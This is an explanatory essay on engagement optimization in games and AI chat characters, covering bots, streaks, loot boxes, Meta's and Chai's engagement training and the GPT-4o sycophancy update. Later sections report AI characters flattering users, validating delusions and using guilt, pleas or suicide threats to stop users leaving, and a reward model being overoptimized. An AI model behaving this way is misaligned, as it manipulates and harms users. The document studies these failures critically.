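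In *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, Yang, Wang and Qiu studied 3,798 players from December 2019 to August 2020, comparing those who began to play in matches with bots to those who stayed in matches without them. According to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026), players in the first group played 16.7% more matches and spent 49.3% more time in the game each week than they otherwise would have. They also spent 27.7% more time playing with friends. The effects were strongest among novices, but more skilled players also played more.

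The percentages need care because they seem inconsistent. Matches became shorter after the bots arrived, so the number of matches should have risen by a larger percentage than the time spent playing, but the reported rise is smaller. This discrepancy seems to come from the statistical method, which takes logarithms and handles weeks without any play badly. Yang, Wang and Qiu acknowledge this problem in their appendix, where a method better suited to such data gives a 78% increase in matches. In another calculation, the average player gained about a quarter of a match and two and a half minutes of play a week. These gains are small because many people in the sample hardly played.

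Nobody assigned players to bots at random. A person can enter the bot group only in a week when she plays, which makes that week look unusually active. The share of matches that people played with friends rose by about 34 percentage points in the first week but by only 8 to 11 points in the following weeks. The later figures are probably a better guide and still suggest a lasting effect. Yang, Wang and Qiu also found no significant change in waiting times, so bots don't seem to have increased play by filling matches faster.

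Their explanation is that beating bots makes people feel capable and useful to their team. As evidence, they report that players eliminated more opponents after the change. But easier opponents would raise that number even if players had not improved or gained confidence. Interviews with ten players give more direct support. One said matches with bots helped restore their confidence after a run of bad games, and another was reluctant to join friends in matches without bots for fear of letting them down.

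### Do unlabelled bots deceive players?

*PUBG*'s makers announced the bots publicly and, according to TechRaptor's *PUBG Update 7.1 Adds Bots To Public Games To Balance Skill Gap* (2020), tried to make them move like real players. The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026) explains that players knew some opponents were bots but couldn't tell which, and that they could choose modes with only human players. Players could also identify the bots afterwards in the match records.

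This is more disclosure than a player gets when a puzzle game secretly makes a board easier, but it may still leave her with a false idea of how well she did. Suppose she faces 40 bots and 59 people in a match, and she is three times as likely to eliminate any given bot as any given person. Bots will then make up about 67% of the opponents she eliminates (120/179), although they are only 40% of the opponents she faces. Even if she knew the exact number of bots, she could easily think that most of the opponents she had beaten were human.

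The designers benefit from this mistake. Yang told George Mason University that the effect depends partly on whether players find their wins meaningful, and that they may value a win less if the opponent is obviously artificial. If so, labeling the bots would remove some of the extra play, which gives the company a reason not to label them. Under the four tests of manipulation, the influence is partly covert, and some of its effect depends on players not noticing it.

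The best defence of the practice is that many players seem to like it. The people Yang, Wang and Qiu interviewed knew about the bots, and several described matches with them as more relaxed or as good practice. Beginners who win a few matches before facing experts may enjoy the game more and learn faster. Players can check the records and choose a human-only mode, so *PUBG* on computers looks more like a game with a handicap than a fraud. The defence is weaker for players who missed the announcement, or who buy equipment because they think they are beating real people.

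A game that presents bots as people deceives its players, even if they have more fun as a result. After PUBG Mobile's release, Birch reported in *PUBG Mobile Uses Bots to Make You Think You're Better* that the game never explicitly said it used bots and that its publishers had not commented.

It is getting harder for players to protect themselves by spotting bots, as they may once have done. For *Bot or Not*, researchers released an online game in which bots took over from human players. People could detect bots that followed hand-written rules, but they couldn't distinguish the original players from bots that had learned from human behaviour. As more games adopt bots that learn this way, players will have to rely more on the company to tell them who they are playing.

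## Running events, rewards and offers

Difficulty and matchmaking affect people who are already playing. Live operations, which are the events, rewards, offers, messages and experiments a studio runs after releasing a game, also affect whether players open the game and whether they pay. Studio staff still make many of these decisions, but if they keep whatever raises a metric, the game can end up optimized for something none of them chose.

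### A week in a live game

Suppose a puzzle game has 100,000 active players. On Monday, the live operations team divides them into newcomers, regulars who have never paid and past buyers. It plans a treasure hunt for everyone, a $2 starter pack for the regulars and a $20 bundle for the past buyers. Within each group, it randomly gives some players a hunt with five stages and others a hunt with ten. On Sunday, it compares return rates and sales, then uses the better version as the starting point for next week's event.

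*Experimentation in Gaming* (Runge, 2025) describes the pressures on this cycle. Many teams work to weekly schedules, so they can test a weekly event for a week at most. A "bias towards action" leaves them little time to work out what they expect and why. Managers often want to measure the effect of every change, but each release allows only a few good experiments.

Within studios, marketers want to charge different players different amounts, while game teams worry about fairness and the community's reaction. Runge often sees studios compromise by varying prices by country, with the highest at most double the lowest, and making targeted offers to individual players. In the example, the regulars and the past buyers see different bundles, so they can't easily tell who got the better deal.

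### Reasons to return and costs of staying away

A daily reward gives players something for opening the game, but its effect also depends on what happens when they miss a day. Unity's *Daily Rewards*, a guide from the maker of a widely used game engine, describes a calendar of increasingly valuable prizes in which missing a day only delays the next prize. Microsoft's PlayFab offers developers a ready-made system that bases the prize on how many days in a row a player has signed in, so missing a day also breaks the player's streak.

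People will work to protect a streak for its own sake. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven studies in which people were more likely to continue an activity if a log showed them an unbroken streak than if it showed a broken one, regardless of what they had actually done. The difference was larger when people blamed themselves for the break and smaller when they could repair the streak. Studios can profit from such repairs. In *Dragon City Mobile*, players can recover a missed reward by watching an advertisement, and GameAnalytics suggests that studios could charge in-game currency instead.

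There is also field evidence from outside games. In *Streaks to Success?*, Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60,000 pupils in Peru to receive various messages about a maths app, or no messages, during their summer holiday. Only 5.3% of the pupils who received no messages used the app. Streak messages raised this share by 2.8 percentage points and personalized reminders by 3.8. Among pupils who used the app at all, streak messages raised the share of weeks in which they used it by 9.4 points and personalized reminders by 6.9. This suggests that streaks are better at keeping people than at attracting them, although the messages also affected which pupils used the app and so were included in the second comparison. The researchers found no sign that streak messages discouraged anyone. But Khan Academy, an educational site, dropped its streaks because it feared that broken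 ones would demotivate learners.

A battle pass is a series of rewards that players unlock by playing during a season of several weeks, usually with better rewards for those who pay. Suppose a $10 pass takes 60 hours to complete in a ten-week season, or about 51 minutes a day. A buyer who takes three weeks off must then play about 73 minutes a day to get everything she paid for. Limited-time items put similar pressure on purchases, because someone who would rather think for a month has to decide this week. Frommel and Mandryk (2022), in *Daily Quests or Daily Pests?*, found that players experience daily and seasonal rewards as beneficial, as negative, or as an obligation or chore. This supports the idea that some people return out of duty, but it doesn't show how much of their play is due to it.

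Loot boxes make the reward for paying unpredictable. *Needs, Passions and Loot Boxes* (2023) notes that they share an intermittent reward schedule with gambling, so only some purchases are rewarded. A buyer who has opened five disappointing boxes can still hope that the sixth will be better. The way games present the odds may encourage this hope. According to *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025), *Apex Legends* combines the chance of getting a lower-tier item with the chances of getting anything rarer, and *Counter-Strike* shows how rare a category is without giving exact probabilities. Video creators add to the distortion by publishing highlights of only their best wins.

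### How testing can select for costly absence

Suppose the team now tests ten versions of an event on 10,000 players each and keeps the one with the highest seven-day retention. The last column of this invented table shows how returning players would answer if the studio also asked them why they came back.

| Version | Returned on day 7 | Returned because they wanted to play |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's event, unchanged | 40.0% | 38.0% |
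| New artwork | 40.1% | 38.2% |
| Longer story | 40.3% | 38.6% |
| Countdown on a shop item | 40.6% | 37.4% |
| Extra free lives | 40.8% | 39.1% |
| Two reminders a day | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| Shared goal for teams | 41.0% | 38.9% |
| New levels | 41.2% | 39.6% |
| Bigger prize on day 7 | 41.5% | 37.9% |
| A missed day cancels all progress | 43.0% | 36.0% |

The last version has the highest return rate, although fewer people wanted to play it than any other version. The share who came back only for some other reason, such as to protect their progress, rose from 2% to 7%. The studio's dashboard would show a gain of three percentage points but not the reason for it.

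The rule for picking winners favoured ideas that penalize absence. The designer who proposed cancelling progress may have wanted to help players form a habit, and the manager who approved the test may have had no opinion. If one idea in ten increases the penalty for absence, and such ideas win 40% of weekly tests, the game will contain 20 of them after 50 weeks. Choosing ideas at random would have left it with about five.

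A short test also ends before many players lose their streaks. If each player has a 5% chance of missing any given day, 70% will still have an unbroken streak after a week, but only 21% after a month. A player who quits in week three because her streak broke still counts as a success in the seven-day figure.

Some versions win by chance. With 10,000 players per version, random variation typically moves each retention figure by about half a percentage point. If all ten versions were equally good, the winner would on average look about 0.75 points better than it was.

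Analysts may also read too much into the metric. *Treatment Effect Estimation Amidst Dynamic Network Interference in Online Gaming Experiments* (2024) analyses a two-week experiment with 58,565 players of a Tencent game. It describes a rise in the engagement metric as generally a sign of more involvement and satisfaction. In the example above, that interpretation would be correct for the new levels but not for the winner.

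In real tests, harsher rules don't always increase engagement. Duolingo, a language-learning app, says it uses "loss aversion", people's tendency to dislike losing things, to keep learners practising. But when it let them hold up to two "streak freezes", which protect a streak on missed days, the number of people learning each day rose by 0.38%.

Even so, Duolingo learned from testing to be more forgiving with some learners than with others. Its retention manager, quoted by Lenny Distilled, says the company ran over 600 experiments on streaks in four years. He recommends giving people more flexibility when they start a streak than when their streak is long. This gives the least flexibility to the people with the longest streaks to lose, though it may well be the best policy for retention.

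### Automating offers and notifications

A bandit algorithm, which shifts traffic towards the better option while an experiment is still running, can take over part of this cycle. Duolingo's engineers describe one that the company uses to choose among reminders written by its staff, counting a completed lesson as success. They began with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Learners with long streaks often complete a lesson whatever message they get, which made reminders aimed at them look unusually effective, so the engineers compared each reminder only with others sent to similar learners. They also made the system avoid reminders a learner had recently received, because repetition makes them less effective.

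Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform, uses a bandit algorithm to choose which contests each user sees. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a test on 6 million users in early 2025, followed by a rollout to all users from May. The reward gives revenue a weight of 1.0, and short-term engagement and long-term retention 0.5 each. If all three used the same scale, a contest that raised revenue by two units and lowered retention by three would score 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is higher than the score of a contest that changed nothing. This trade-off is written down, unlike the goal that emerged from the ten-version test, so anyone at the company who can see the weights can argue about it.

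*Large-scale User Game Lifecycle Representation Learning* (2025) describes a system that recommends items inside a game. Its inputs include a player's favourite characters, recent match results and past spending in the game's shop, and its designers judge it by the share of players who buy. If people tend to buy after losing, such a system could learn to make its offers after losses, and its designers couldn't tell from the higher purchase rate why more players were buying.

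Reinforcement learning can decide whether to send a notification at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains how Facebook's Horizon system does this, outside games. It estimates the long-term value of sending the message, Q(send), and of dropping it, Q(drop), and sends it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(Q(send) − Q(drop))))

The policy sends a message with 50% probability if sending and not sending have equal value, and with 73% probability if sending is worth one unit more. A separate controller keeps the overall message rate close to the previous system's, so the policy can't raise its reward just by sending everyone more messages. The system retrains every day on the data it generates.

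Language models can now write the messages too. *PushGen* (2025), which also concerns a service outside games, reports that text from such a model raised the click rate by 14% over the automated messages it replaced. Clicks are a weak proxy, though. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a marketplace's notification experiment in which a reward available on the same day favoured the messages that did worst on the outcome the company cared about. Measuring over a longer period reversed the result. Analysts could detect the problem in old logs before deploying the bandit.

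### Rewarding the next visit

Some companies skip the faster proxies and reward a system for bringing people back. A well-documented example is Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, which Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe. Whenever a user requests more videos, eight models predict her responses to each candidate, such as how long she will watch and whether she will comment. The learning system decides how much weight each prediction gets, and the app shows her the six videos with the highest totals. When she next opens the app, the system receives the time that has passed since her last session. It tries to minimize

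T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the first session, T₂ the gap after the second, and so on, and γ is 0.95.

Because these gaps usually last hours, the signal is slow and noisy. A user's return may also depend on the day of the week or the news. Cai and colleagues therefore divide each gap by a predicted gap and train separate policies for very active and less active users. They also reward watch time and interactions during the session, so the system optimizes more than return visits.

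A live experiment compared it with the existing method. After about 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention rose by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. These effects are small, but for an app with 100 million daily users, a 0.2% increase is 200,000 more people a day.

*AURO* (2023) describes a later system, tested for two weeks on a video platform with about 25 million active users a day. Compared with Cai and colleagues' system, it raised seven-day retention by 0.138 per thousand, with a margin of 0.089, and also raised viewing time, clicks and comments. Another algorithm in the same test raised clicks by 1.4 per thousand but reduced viewing time by 0.7 per thousand. The researchers suggest that such algorithms may favour very amusing short videos or very cheap goods, which many people click on but don't reflect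 individual interests.

Cai and colleagues' reward records only when a user came back, though they say that retention reflects satisfaction. Someone who returns after two hours because she loved the videos earns the system the same reward as someone who returns because she can't concentrate on her work. Kuaishou's system can do little more than reorder videos. If a game gave the same reward to a system that controlled streaks, expiry dates and discounts, that system could shorten the gaps between visits by making players lose out when they stay away, as the ten-version test did.

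### Pricing a loot box

Studios can optimize a loot box's price and contents as well as the timing of an offer. *Loot Box Pricing and Design*, by Chen, Elmachtoub and colleagues, models a game with N items, each worth μ on average to the player. She knows the odds and what every item is worth to her, and duplicates are worth nothing. She keeps buying boxes as long as the expected value of the next one is at least its price.

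In a traditional box, every item is equally likely each time, including those she already owns. Once she owns a fraction x of the items, the next box is worth about (1 − x)μ, so at price p she stops when (1 − x)μ = p. With many items, reaching that point takes about N ln(μ/p) boxes, and the company earns

p × N ln(μ/p)

This is largest when p = μ/e, or about 37% of μ. She then buys about N boxes and collects 63% of the items.

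The company can instead sell a box that never contains duplicates. The average value of the items the player is missing then stays close to μ until she owns almost all of them, so the company can charge nearly μ and sell her nearly everything.

The table applies these results to a game with 1,000 items worth $1 each on average. For comparison, it also covers selling the items separately at the best single price, assuming their values are spread evenly between $0 and $2.

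| | Sold separately | Traditional box | Box without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.00 | $0.37 | about $1.00 |
| Purchases | 500 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Different items obtained | 500 | 632 | about 1,000 |
| Total paid | $500 | $368 | about $1,000 |
| Value of the items minus the price paid | $250 | $264 | about $0 |

The box without duplicates leaves the player with almost no benefit, even though it looks more generous. If the items were sold separately, she would buy only the ones worth more to her than their price and keep the difference. The box takes away that choice, so the company can charge for the average value of an item, and with many items her good and bad luck cancel out. A revenue-maximizing company can therefore capture nearly all the value of its items, even when the buyer is fully informed and rational.

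Chen and colleagues also find that a company can earn significantly more by misreporting the odds, even if the false odds give the right value on average. Letting players trade in unwanted items from a traditional box raises players' benefit by at most 1.4%. The researchers suggest that companies still sell traditional boxes because the format predates video games, trade-ins can raise its revenue, and customers who benefit from a purchase may be worth more in the long run. The model's objective doesn't include this long-run value, so a system rewarded only for box revenue would ignore it.

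Real catalogues are more complicated. *Algorithms for Loot Box Design* proves that finding the best price and odds is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. It does give workable methods for some kinds of buyers. All of these calculations can be done without accounting for some buyers' gambling problems.

### Dark patterns and the question of intent

*Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (Zagal, Björk and Lewis, 2013) introduced a vocabulary for designs like these. Dupont and Malliet (2021) explain that a dark pattern is one a creator intentionally uses to cause negative experiences that go against players' interests and probably happen without their consent. Temporal patterns get people to play for longer than they expected, for instance by making them return at set times. Monetary patterns tempt them to spend more, for example by charging them to skip a tedious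 task. Social patterns use players' relationships, for example by rewarding them for recruiting friends.

*Designing for monetization* (Gutiérrez-Manjón, Gómez-García and Bonales-Daimiel, 2026) uses the same three categories to examine nine of the highest-grossing free-to-play games of 2024, and treats dark patterns as core monetization strategies. A sample of nine top earners can't show how common such patterns are in games generally, or whether they explain these games' high earnings.

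The definition fits a designer who sets out to trap people better than it fits a testing process. Cancelling progress after a missed day looks like a temporal dark pattern, but in the ten-version example nobody intended a negative experience. Zagal and colleagues say they want to contribute to a discussion of values in games, not to criticize creators, so it makes sense to ask what a feature does to players, whoever or whatever selected it. Intent becomes relevant again once the studio learns why the feature won, because keeping the feature after that means choosing its effect.

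### What players get from events

Studios can reply that event purchases by a few players fund games that most people play for free. Events also give people new things to do. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of a mobile game in which players who acquired a new character played nearly 33% more the following week. Keen players may acquire more characters anyway, but at least some of the increase probably came from enjoying the new one.

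Even streaks and loot boxes have defenders. Barasch told CU Boulder (2023) that she sees streaks as a "win-win" because people who track an activity are usually pushing themselves to accomplish something. This argument is more convincing for language lessons than for a game that people play to relax. *Designing Loot Boxes* argues that loot boxes can raise social welfare by offering items cheaply to people who wouldn't pay the normal price. But social welfare usually includes the company's profit. In Chen and colleagues' model, the box without duplicates creates the most total value because nearly every item reaches a player who wants it, but the company gets almost all of that value.

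Purchases make free play possible, but relying on them also gives studios a reason to use the harsher mechanics. In *Feedback to the European Commission's Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment*, written for a working group that includes industry representatives, Sas, Krack and colleagues (2025) say that the free-to-play model creates strong incentives for dark patterns. They also caution against calling designs "addictive", because excessive play often stems from existing psychological problems and a design's effects depend on the person.

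The studios' argument is much stronger for new levels than for cancelled progress. In the ten-version example, new levels raised retention by 1.2 points and also increased the share of people who returned because they wanted to play. Choosing them over the winning version would lower retention by 1.8 points, or 1,800 returning players out of 100,000. A studio that says it can't afford this would need to show that those players bring in enough money to keep the game running.

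## Training conversational characters on engagement

A matchmaking system can choose only among the players who are waiting, and a reminder system only among the reminders its staff have written. A character that runs on a language model can say almost anything, including compliments, questions about a player's day and pleas not to leave. In the test of ten event versions, someone had to propose cancelling players' progress before the test could select it. A character will sometimes plead with a player to stay without anyone proposing it, because the text that language models learn from contains many such pleas. If users tend to keep chatting afterwards, training on engagement can make these pleas more common.

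Two companies, Chai and Meta, have described this kind of training in detail. Their characters serve much the same purpose as a talkative companion in a role-playing game, though neither account concerns a conventional game.

### Picking the most engaging reply

Chai runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and simple method. For each message from a user, a language model wrote four possible replies. A reward model, trained to predict human preference or behaviour, scored all four, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. The method didn't change the chat model, which the researchers had already tuned on novels because ordinary conversations made its replies bland.

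The reward models learned from what users did after each reply, so nobody had to rate replies by hand. One predicted whether the user would keep chatting, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a new one, and a third whether the user would do both. The researchers tested each reward model on a separate group of new users and compared these groups over 30 days with a group that received unselected replies.

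| What the reward model predicted | Change in average chat length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User carries on chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three rewards, the one that lengthened chats the most brought back the fewest users, so a company that measured only chat length would have chosen the wrong reward for retaining them. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is unlikely to be due to chance. Asking for a new reply is a mild complaint, and avoiding such complaints seems to have brought back more people than prolonging each chat.

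Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a character captivating talk to it longer and return more often. That is plausible, but they didn't measure whether users were glad to have spent the extra time.

### Meta's training cycle

Meta went further and repeatedly retrained the chat model itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve engagement. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight between then and spring 2025.

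Each round starts with recent chats. Meta filters them for safety and privacy, removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample, so that a few popular characters don't dominate. Trained annotators then read these chats or hold new ones, and choose the more engaging of two possible replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some of the poor replies.

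These choices train the main reward model, which gives every reply a score. It uses the Bradley-Terry model again, with replies in place of players, so the further one reply scores above another, the higher the predicted chance that an annotator prefers it. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

Reward models predict annotators' preferences only roughly, because people disagree about what is engaging. A model trained on all the data up to late December 2024 matched annotators' choices on 75% of pairs from existing chats and 65% of pairs from chats the annotators held themselves. Earlier reward models had done little better than chance on newer batches of those live chats. A company that stopped collecting new rankings would soon be training its characters on an outdated estimate of what people like.

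Meta then trains the chat model. Candidate models write several replies to each message in a set of recent chats, and the best-scoring reply becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The chat model learns to imitate these examples, along with others that teach it safety and general skills. In the reinforcement learning stage, it writes several replies to each message, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

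Meta drew the main reward from annotators' preferences. It also trained models to predict users' behaviour, and used predictions of whether the user would continue within ten minutes and whether she would give a thumbs-up to help select training examples. It kept both predictions out of reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when characters were thanking them or wishing them good night, so the thumbs-up prediction favoured flattery. It also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users rarely gave a thumbs-up to the question but did give one to the answer that followed.

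The round ends with a seven-day A/B test, in which Meta typically gives the new model to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%. Meta measures breadth, the average share of days on which a user engages, and depth, the average amount of engagement during the week among users who engage. If users chatted on an average of one day in the seven, an 8.8% rise in breadth would bring that to about 1.09 days. If those who chatted sent an average of 50 messages that week, a 19.4% rise in depth would bring that to about 60. Meta publishes only the percentages, so the actual averages are unknown.

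The reinforcement learning stage rewards each reply separately, as if the discount factor γ were zero, so a reply that increases engagement ten messages later gets no credit for it. But Meta evaluates each version over a week of use and trains the next version partly on chats from the last one. In one A/B test, training on chats from the latest model instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Selecting and retraining models this way can favour longer-term strategies, as with the retrained short-term predictors that Carroll and colleagues discuss.

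### When the reward and engagement came apart

The table shows the results for the eight deployed versions. The win rate is the share of chats in which the reward model scores the new version's reply above the previous version's. Meta calculated it separately for chats with real users and chats with internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, real users | Win rate, internal testers |
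|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as gains in both breadth and depth, but in their figures version 8's breadth fell slightly, a drop that chance could easily explain. If every change in breadth had lasted, the eight changes would compound to a rise of about 21%, but a seven-day test can't show whether a gain lasts.

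Version 12 was the failure, with lower depth and almost no change in breadth, even though it had the highest win rate of any version on real users' chats. The reward model was trained on a limited set of replies, and its scores were least reliable for replies unlike those. Training a chat model hard for a high score tends to push it towards replies that the reward model overrates. Something similar happens when a studio tests ten equally good versions of an event and picks the one that scores best, because that version's lead is due to measurement error.

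Meta responded with a rule that the win rate should stay below 65% and ideally near 60%. The results only modestly support this rule. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% and the largest gain in breadth, although Nie and colleagues say that the versions after 12 stayed within the limit. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Nie and colleagues recommend watching this gap too, but a single failure is too little evidence to set a precise threshold on either measure.

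Training can also strengthen a habit that it doesn't reward. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so including them could not raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the model copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in each chat.

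### What Meta measured about its users

*CharacterFlywheel* does cover some harms. Automatic filters block unsafe messages and replies, and Meta deploys a new model only after it passes safety tests, which include attempts by testers to provoke harmful replies. Nie and colleagues also track how often characters refuse harmless requests, lecture the user or break their creators' instructions. In tests with internal users, the share of replies that broke these instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

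All these measures describe the replies. Nie and colleagues don't report whether users became less lonely, slept worse, saw their friends less or regretted the time they spent, even though they say the chats centred on entertainment, social connection and wellbeing. The average engagement results could also hide harm to a minority of users.

Some of the gains probably reflect better characters. People have good reason to prefer a character that stays in role, answers harmless questions and doesn't lecture them. Letting characters create images on request raised breadth by 1.7%, and that isn't obviously manipulative. But the measures can't distinguish these improvements from less welcome changes. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% to 63% by version 8, which Nie and colleagues treat as progress, though it would also have risen if the characters had started praising bad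 ideas.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

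OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can favor flattery even when no one means to reward it. In a hypothetical example, a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the frank reply wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.4.

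The update did well in automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

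*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times investigation of the company's decisions, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* relays its finding that the company overruled concerns from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone when A/B tests showed users kept coming back. In its own account, OpenAI says it tests usage patterns, among other things, but puts more emphasis on whether users like the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success.

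The newspaper also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't measure the effect of the April update, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already receiving emails about strange conversations in March. The count also doesn't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

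The GPT-4o episode shows a gap in Meta's safeguards against overoptimization. An A/B test caught the problem with version 12 because engagement depth fell even though the reward model's score rose. With GPT-4o, the A/B test contributed to the problem, because people came back to a model that was bad for some of them. Keeping the win rate below 65% protects a company when its reward model predicts engagement poorly, but it doesn't protect users from harm when the predictions are accurate.

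OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. The testers' unease was better evidence than users' return rate, though it was hard to quantify.

### What characters reply to a goodbye

A goodbye is a useful moment to study because the user has just said she wants to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to one. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified the replies.

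In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. In some replies, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it implied that leaving would hurt it, hinted at something the user would miss, or described holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

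De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
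|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Character is hurt and needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| User is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Character demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Character grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Character has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

Curiosity explained much of the response to the "one more thing" reply, while ratings of enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 chats in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% of people answered politely, as they might with a human.

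A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral one. The "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It made people more curious but didn't increase their enjoyment. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of two selves, the impulsive self wants to hear the "one more thing" even though the considered self has decided to stop.

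The last column of the table matters most for a company that optimizes over the long run. Pleading and physical restraint made people want to quit, so a system that tracked retention might learn to avoid them. The "one more thing" reply produced the most extra engagement and did not significantly change people's intention to quit, so optimizing over a longer period would not necessarily remove it. People did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral reply.

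These effects are small in absolute terms. The most effective reply kept people less than a minute and a half longer than a neutral one did, and the participants were paid volunteers who had just met the character. Intending to quit an imaginary app is also different from quitting a real one. In records from three other chat services, people said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations. But they did so more often in long conversations, so people who chat at length would get these replies most often.

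### Trying to leave a companion

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. Companions often ended their replies with a question, even when the conversation had reached a natural close. One woman had planned to delete her app after an exam, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. Another tried to break up with a character that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself if she left.

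One participant's companion would start arguments and block her. Her attempts to win him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay to continue. This benefits the company, whether or not anyone planned it. Other replies supported time away from the companion. The woman with the exam once told hers that she wanted to go out and talk to people, and it encouraged her, but added that it would always be there.

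Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users. Their evidence supports only the claim that some companions behave this way. They spoke to few people, recruited some who had already posted publicly about their relationships, and saw only the chats that participants chose to share. They didn't examine how any of the models had been trained.

De Freitas and colleagues likewise leave open whether the replies they found come from training, developers' instructions or something else. Several explanations are plausible. Language models learn from fiction, in which lovers plead and villains grab people by the arm. Users write many of the characters themselves, and the one that threatened suicide was based on a book character with a mental illness. Some participants in Chen and Hiniker's study had relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude,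 which are not specialized companion apps.

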